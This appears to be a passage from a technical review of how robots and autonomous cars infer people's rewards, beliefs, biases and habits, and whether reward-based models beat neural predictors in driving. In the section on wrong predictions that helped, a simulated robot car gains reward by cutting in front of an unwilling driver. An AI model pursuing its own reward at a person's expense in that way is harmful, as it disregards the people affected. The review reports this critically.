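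Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer from a person's behaviour what she believes her actions will do. They assume she follows the noisily rational formula, but with Q-values based on those beliefs. They give her tasks with known goals and search for the beliefs that make her actions most probable. The tasks must have different goals to rule out the belief that every action leads straight to the goal, which would explain anything she did in a single task.

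Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They crashed often. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, where the forces are weaker. The researchers then had a computer replace each command with one that would produce, in the real game, the movement the player's command would have produced in the slower version. With this help, players landed far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both).

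This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if it ran at a lower speed. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would make the game easier for anyone.

Reddy and colleagues simulated people who confused the controls in a grid world, and tested how this affected the rewards learned from their behaviour. Maximum causal entropy learned the wrong rewards when it assumed that these people understood the controls. It learned accurate rewards when it instead used the beliefs inferred from the earlier tasks.

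### Things people overlook

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans as though only some of the objects around her existed. They start from a theory in cognitive science that people simplify a situation by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the number of things they have to keep in mind. Someone overtaking on a motorway needs to think about the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but not about one parked at the roadside. The probability that she attends to a set of objects C is

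P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the reward she would really earn if she planned around only those objects, and |C| is the number of those objects. H(C) is her bias towards or against noticing certain things. For example, a driver from southern California may tend to overlook ice.

In the researchers' toy driving world, a driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and a car on ice slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. With a bias of −10 for each patch of ice, a driver will probably attend to a patch only if doing so improves her result by more than 11 points. In one scene, she drives over the first patch and avoids the second. With a bias of −100, she drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars.

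Banerjee and colleagues then gave 100 simulated trips by a driver with the −10 bias to an inverse reinforcement learning program that assumed she noticed everything. The program was given the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice. It could also adjust the discount factor, the rate of purely random actions and β, but its best imitation was still more erratic than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. She used two patches of ice between traffic cones about equally often, while the imitation used one and largely avoided the other.

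In this case, the wrong model predicted poorly even in the scene used for training. A reward with a separate value for each square would probably have fitted better, but it would imply that the driver likes particular patches of ice, and it would be useless for prediction once the ice melted.

The researchers' own method could often recover a driver's biases, but in the toy world a tendency to overlook parked cars was hard to detect, because the danger made the simulated drivers attend to them anyway. In ten scenes from real traffic, the method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from the equivalent of 12 minutes' driving each. A robot seldom watches a stranger for that long, and the study did not test the method on human drivers.

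### Habits

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the best, but she has taken route A four days in a row. If the robot already knows her reward function, the noisily rational model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that a person draws a whole policy once and then keeps to it:

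p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward she can expect from following it. Good policies are still more probable than bad ones, but in the new model each action carries information about later actions. If someone regularly walks around a table and the routes to the left and right are equally good, the noisily rational model gives each route a probability of 0.5 however often she passes. With the settings from Laidlaw and Dragan's main experiments, the new model's probability that she will go right is 0.86 after she has gone right once and 0.92 after she has done so twice.

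The new model also keeps the habit separate from the reward. If the table is gone, the robot will predict that she walks straight across rather than seeking out the right-hand side of the room.

The researchers tested the new model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players make soup together. In all three kitchens, the noisily rational model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did much better, and it adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes.

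The comparison exaggerates the failure of the older, noisily rational model. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model could score well by predicting that players would do nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the older model improved, although the new one still beat it. They also set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players, and a lower value might have suited such erratic behaviour better.

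Knowing people's habits is most useful to a robot that meets the same people repeatedly, such as one that delivers post in an office. A drone that sees a stranger cross a room once has little chance to learn her habits.

### Did she want that, or was it a mistake?

All these explanations compete with the simpler one that the person did what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the question. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour her *planner*, which includes all her biases. An observer sees only what the reward and the planner produce together. If a woman walks straight to a door, at least four combinations fit:

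- She wants to reach the door and plans well.
- She wants to avoid the door and plans as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing, and would walk this way whatever her reward was.
- She gets a reward for each exact step she takes, and never looks beyond the next one.

Recording people in several buildings can narrow down the reward if the observer knows how they plan. It doesn't help here, because the observer can extend all four explanations to cover whatever the person does in the other buildings.

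When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help either. Turning the first explanation into the second takes little more than two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. The third and fourth need little more than a description of her behaviour, which any program that reproduces that behaviour must contain in some form. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, so it is probably longer. They argue for this last claim informally and present it as a conjecture.

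Part of their argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais problem in 1974, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Calling someone's choice a mistake therefore adds information that her behaviour doesn't contain.

Like the other ambiguities in learned rewards, this one is harmless for a drone that only has to avoid the woman in this room. It matters much more for a robot that acts on her behalf, since under the second explanation the robot should keep her away from the door. It also makes forecasts for new places less reliable. The fourth explanation assigns rewards to particular steps in particular rooms, so it gives no prediction for a room where nobody has watched her.

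Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough to infer the rest from data. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. Reddy and colleagues, for example, assumed that players told to land between the flags were trying to do so. The players' behaviour could not prove this, but few people would dispute it, and the assumption let the researchers treat the crashes as evidence about the players' beliefs.

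### How far off can the learned reward be?

No human model is perfect, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

A discouraging theorem by Hong and colleagues covers continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations and any human model, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by making her depart from the model only at the exact actions in the demonstrations. For example, she might be very likely to steer at 3.17 degrees but very unlikely to steer at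 3.16 or 3.18, a pattern that is unlikely in real drivers.

The encouraging theorem excludes such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, in both the model and the real person, to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. Then, on average over possible sets of demonstrations,

squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

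The error in the human model is a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving the model error halves the limit on the reward error. In experiments with simulated biases and one bias derived from real people's play, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

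The theorem is less reassuring when c is small. For a single noisily rational choice with β = 1, c cannot exceed the probability-weighted variance of any feature across the options. If all of a driver's likely manoeuvres are about equally comfortable, c is close to zero, and the theorem permits a large error in the weight on comfort. Hong and colleagues also point out that some environments magnify small differences between rewards, so even a small error in the parameters does not guarantee good behaviour in an unfamiliar place. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic, concluding in a 2024 analysis that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

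Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrational behaviour sometimes hinders reward inference and sometimes helps it, provided the robot models the irrationality correctly. To see how it could help, suppose a shopper halves the value of anything for every extra minute it takes to reach. If she walks past one stall to another two minutes further on, the second must be worth more than four times as much to her. If a perfectly patient shopper made the same choice, the robot would learn only that she values the second stall more.

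A robot that wrongly assumes the impatient shopper is patient will infer, when she stops at the near stall, that she prefers it, although she may value the far one three times as much. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference much more than differences between types of irrationality did.

### Setting β too high

Designers who don't know which biases people have can still try to choose a suitable β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which a robot used various values of β to infer simulated people's rewards from their demonstrations in grid worlds. Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it.

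A high β makes mistakes very unlikely under the model. Suppose someone makes a choice that is 2 points worse than the best one under her true reward. If the robot assumes β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most 0.14. If it assumes β = 10, the limit is about two in a billion, so one such mistake is enough for the robot to all but rule out her true reward. A low β makes the robot learn more slowly from careful people, but it doesn't make the true reward look impossible after a mistake.

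Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by first asking people to pursue a known goal, which again assumes that they do pursue it. Compared with a default of β = 1, the estimated value led to better inferred rewards for simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared mostly about the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When this optimism was strong, no reward made the noisily rational formula resemble their behaviour. In a study with seven real people using deliberately slippery controls, estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations.

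Erring towards a low β is sensible when learning a reward but riskier when forecasting, because a forecast that spreads probability thinly over many positions can lead a planner like the drone's to accept positions close to the person.

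## Does a reward-based model beat a predictor trained directly on behaviour?

A robot can predict what people will do without modelling why they do it. A *direct predictor*, usually a neural network, learns from recordings to forecast someone's next few seconds of movement from their recent movement. If drivers tend to overlook ice or stick to old habits, the network can learn this from the recordings even if no designer thought of it, whereas a reward-based model can represent such behaviour only if its features and choice rule allow it.

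The argument for a reward-based model is that recordings of behaviour never cover every situation. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) describes a network that learns to predict braking from brake lights. This works for most of its training data, but the prediction comes late because the driver is already braking. A model whose reward penalises collisions and running stop signs predicts the braking before the lights come on, even at a junction with no recorded traffic. A reward-based model should also need less data, since it may have only a few weights to learn.

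### A simulated merge

Swamy and colleagues tested these arguments in a driving simulation in 2019. A robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. Another driver starts behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot gets the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of her, which works only if she makes room. If the robot doesn't predict that she will, it waits for her to pass and loses time.

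The driver was a computer program. She maximised a weighted sum of features such as forward progress and closeness to other cars, looked five steps ahead, and could see the robot's plan. The reward-based model assumed exactly this and had to learn only the weights. The direct predictor was a small neural network that took both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan, and output the driver's plan. Both models started with recordings of her driving alone, which contain nothing about how she reacts to other cars. The researchers then added data on her reactions:

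| Method | Data on her reactions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based model | Robot drives near her at constant speed | Merged in front from the start, then improved |
| Neural predictor | Robot drives near her at constant speed | Kept letting her pass |
| Neural predictor | Robot drives with its current predictor and keeps retraining it | Kept letting her pass |
| Neural predictor | The robot's own drives, plus drives planned with the true model of her | Matched the reward-based model with about ten times the data |
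| Model-free learning | Robot learns by trial and error, without predicting her | Needed far more data and never came close |

Retraining on the robot's own drives failed because the robot never tried to merge in front of the driver, so it never recorded her making room. The reward-based model avoided this problem because its reward included a penalty for being close to another car, which implies that she will slow down for a car that pulls in front. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-based model might have failed in the same way from a different starting point. They also contradict themselves about the network trained on near-optimal data. They write in the text that it matched the reward-based model's performance, but in a caption they write that on average it still let the driver pass.

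The conditions favoured the reward-based model because the simulated driver fitted its assumptions perfectly, which no real driver would. The researchers also chose a task in which predicting her reaction was essential. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up behind a driver to get her to move over, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

### Wrong predictions that helped

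Swamy and colleagues next altered the driver in eight ways that broke the reward-based model's assumptions. For example, one version planned only one step ahead, another couldn't see cars in her blind spots, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The reward-based model did better at first with all of them. The network, this time trained on data from near-optimal interaction where possible, eventually matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

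This was because the reward-based model made an error that happened to offset a weakness in the robot's planner, not because it predicted the altered drivers better. The model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, and the planner planned only a few steps ahead. Suppose that over those steps the robot loses 3 points by merging in front of her and 2 by waiting, but merging gains 4 points later. With an accurate forecast, the robot waits, because its planner doesn't count the later gain. If the model wrongly predicts that merging loses only 1 point, the robot merges and ends up 3 points better off than if it had waited.

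The error helped only as measured by the robot's own reward, and the robot gained that reward by cutting in on someone who didn't want to let it in. Swamy and colleagues warn that wrong predictions could do harm in other tasks. They expect networks to outperform the reward-based model eventually, given enough data of the right kind.

The reward-based model also tended to transfer better when the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. Some of this was again luck, because several of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging in front of them easier, and the reward-based model kept predicting that they would make room.

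### Real drivers in unfamiliar conditions

Sun, Jia and Dragan used recordings of real traffic, which avoids the problem of a simulated driver. They compared a neural network with a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning, whose features included speed, smoothness and distance from other cars. Each model saw ten time steps of movement and forecast the next 30. The researchers told both models which route the car was taking, then tested them on familiar conditions and on three kinds of unfamiliar ones. The average errors in metres were:

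| Unfamiliar condition | Network: familiar | Network: unfamiliar | Reward: familiar | Reward: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New roundabout exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Noisy observations | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

In familiar conditions, the network's errors were 27 to 57 per cent lower than the reward-based model's. In unfamiliar conditions, its errors grew by a factor of 4 to 20, while the reward-based model's grew by less than a third. The network sometimes predicted that cars would leave the road or turn sharply towards the wrong exit.

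These tests are better evidence than the simulated merge that rewards are robust, but they put the network at a disadvantage. In the roundabout test, every car in the training data left by the same exit, so training did little to teach the network to use the route it was given. Adding noise to its training data might have prevented much of the failure with noisy observations. Sun and colleagues accept that better networks and training would help, but doubt that they would remove the problem.

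They also combined the two models, using the network by default and switching to the reward-based model when the network seemed unreliable. The most practical way to decide when to switch was to train a second network to recognise bad forecasts, such as those in which a vehicle leaves the road or ignores a stop sign. In familiar conditions, the combination was about as accurate as the network alone. Its error was 0.68 m for new exits and 0.74 m for new maps, lower than either model's alone. With noisy observations, its error was 1.06 m, slightly higher than that of the reward-based model alone.

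Other ways of deciding when to switch worked less well. The researchers trained five copies of the network and treated differences between their forecasts as a warning, but the copies often made the same wrong forecast. The researchers also compared the forecast with what the driver did. This was perfectly reliable after 30 steps, but the forecast period had ended by then. When they made the comparison after five steps, the error for new exits was 0.82 m, no better than using the reward throughout.

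### Current forecasters and rare encounters

Direct predictors are now the norm in driving. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) says that AI is already widely deployed for prediction and that many products are commercially mature, though this doesn't show what any particular company uses. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls imitation of recorded driving the dominant approach to both forecasting and simulating traffic.

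The leading models differ mainly in how they produce a trajectory. Some output several complete trajectories at once. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it into a plausible movement. Others, like language models, build their output one piece at a time, using a fixed vocabulary of short movements. In SMART, a widely used model of this type, each piece lasts half a second.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance in the encounters that matter most. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) examined 16,756 pairs of cars from a standard set of driving recordings. Only 351 pairs had paths that crossed or merged within a few seconds of each other. The researchers set aside 41 of these encounters to test whether forecasters could predict which car would go first. AgentFormer, an older neural forecaster, was right from the start in 56 per cent of them,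 compared with 78 per cent for a forecast that assumed constant velocity.

Hugenholtz and colleagues also built a forecaster that resembles a crude reward-based model. It combined possible speeds for the two cars, discarded combinations that led to a collision, and ranked the rest by average speed. Its top forecast was right from the start in 73 per cent of encounters. Its five forecasts always included the right answer, while AgentFormer's five did so in 80 per cent of encounters. But the researchers had given it both cars' routes. With only 41 encounters, none of these percentages is precise. Most of the recordings also began less than six seconds before the outcome became inevitable, when the cars' speeds may already have shown which car would go first.

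Newer networks also miss sudden events. *SAIL* (2026) presents a forecaster designed for rare situations, but in some of the reported failures it predicts nearly constant speed while the real car brakes hard for a hazard that nothing in its earlier movement hinted at. A reward-based model would not help if the robot can't see the hazard either. It might have helped in another case, where a car stopped at a stop line and the network predicted that it would keep going.

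Rarity explains only part of the problem. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) examines a model that learns to navigate cities from videos. About 14 per cent of rare episodes were among its worst, compared with 5 per cent of all episodes, but three quarters of its worst episodes were not rare. In encounters with scooters and cyclists, the model mainly made errors in predicting movement and judging the risk of collision.

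### Reactions that nobody recorded

A robot considering a merge needs to know how people would react to it, but the recordings may contain no similar merge. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether neural networks react to manoeuvres that differ from the recorded ones. It changed the self-driving car's path in 2,636 recorded scenes, usually so that the car would hit another vehicle if everyone else moved as recorded, and had the networks control the surrounding vehicles. With the three best networks, those vehicles caused an average of 0.14 collisions per scene, compared with 0.98 when they replayed their recorded movements, so the networks reacted to most of the conflicts.

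In the usual test, where the same networks also control the self-driving car, their average was only about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the networks' unfamiliarity with situations outside the recordings. Some of it must have other causes, since a network that controls every car can coordinate them, and the researchers chose manoeuvres that required a reaction. They didn't test a model with a learned reward, so the results don't show whether one would have reacted better.

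Simulated traffic is getting better at reacting to a self-driving car. In *AutoWorld* (2026), a car driven by a separate planner collided with simulated vehicles at a rate of 10 to 13 per cent, compared with 35 to 38 per cent with an earlier traffic model. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a model that generates video of traffic responding to a car's actions, and human raters preferred its videos to those of rival models.

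### Do drivers trained on a reward behave like people?

In *self-play*, researchers give many simulated cars the same reward and let them learn by trial and error, each driving among copies of itself. If the reward captures what people want, and people pursue it well, the cars should learn to drive like people.

Cornelisse and colleagues used a simple reward, +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. After 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, the cars rarely crashed into each other, but they drove much too fast. The likely reason is the discount factor, which makes earlier arrivals worth more, whereas people usually want to arrive on time. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53.

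To correct this, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then repeated the self-play with an added penalty for giving low probability to actions that this network considered likely. The cars now took 64 steps on average instead of 38. The table compares both versions with a variant of SMART trained on far more human data. Collisions are those the tested car caused among replayed human traffic, and the realism score measures how closely movements resemble recorded ones:

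| Simulated driver | Human data | Collisions | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The combination drives best of the three among people, at least when their movements are replayed from recordings and can't change in response. SMART still imitates people most closely, which matters more for prediction.

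*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) found the same advantage for imitation. In 1,000 difficult scenes, the imitation model SMART had an average position error of 3.7 m, compared with 6.5 m for self-play with a simple reward. Adding reward terms for things like comfort and keeping to the lane made the cars' movements slightly more realistic but raised the position error to between 7.3 and 9.8 m.

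Another weakness of self-play as a model of people is that the cars adapt to driving among copies of themselves. The cars that Distelzweig and colleagues trained almost never caused collisions with their copies, but caused them at least ten times as often among cars following a standard set of traffic rules. Longer training did not close the gap.

Researchers in both studies wrote the rewards by hand. The results are evidence against guessing a driver's reward and optimising it hard, but neither study tested a reward learned from human driving.

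### Letting a reward choose among proposals

Another way to combine the approaches is to generate several trajectories with a network and rank them with a learned reward. The network can produce manoeuvres that designers would not have listed, and the reward can rule out those that leave the road or cause a crash. The noisily rational formula then turns the reward scores into probabilities.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar planner in city traffic, but it generates its proposals as simple curves. A neural network forecasts how the surrounding traffic would respond to each one, and a learned reward ranks them. Giving the network the car's intended path made its forecasts about 10 per cent more accurate. On average, the best of the planner's three top-ranked trajectories ended 2.78 m from where the human driver did. A network that chose a speed and lane directly had an error of 5.66 m,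 but it was scored on a single attempt rather than the best of three.

Distelzweig and colleagues use a network to propose plans but rank its proposals with a hand-written score. Their planner first considers 15 options from a rule-based system. If none is acceptable, it uses proposals from a network trained by self-play and checks where each would lead over the next second. In difficult scenes with a mixture of driving styles, the planner scored 57 out of 100, compared with 51 for the network alone and 25 for the rules alone.

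Both systems choose a path for the robot's own car, but the same method could forecast another driver's path, with an accuracy that depends on every part of the system. Huang and colleagues found that their network sometimes failed to predict that other cars would react to an unusual plan, and forecast a collision instead. The planner then rejects the plan because its reward is low, so a robot could again wait for a gap that a driver would have opened for it. The planner made errors even when the researchers gave it the other cars' real future movements. They blame the limited set of proposals and the reward, a weighted sum of features that can't fully represent how people judge a manoeuvre.
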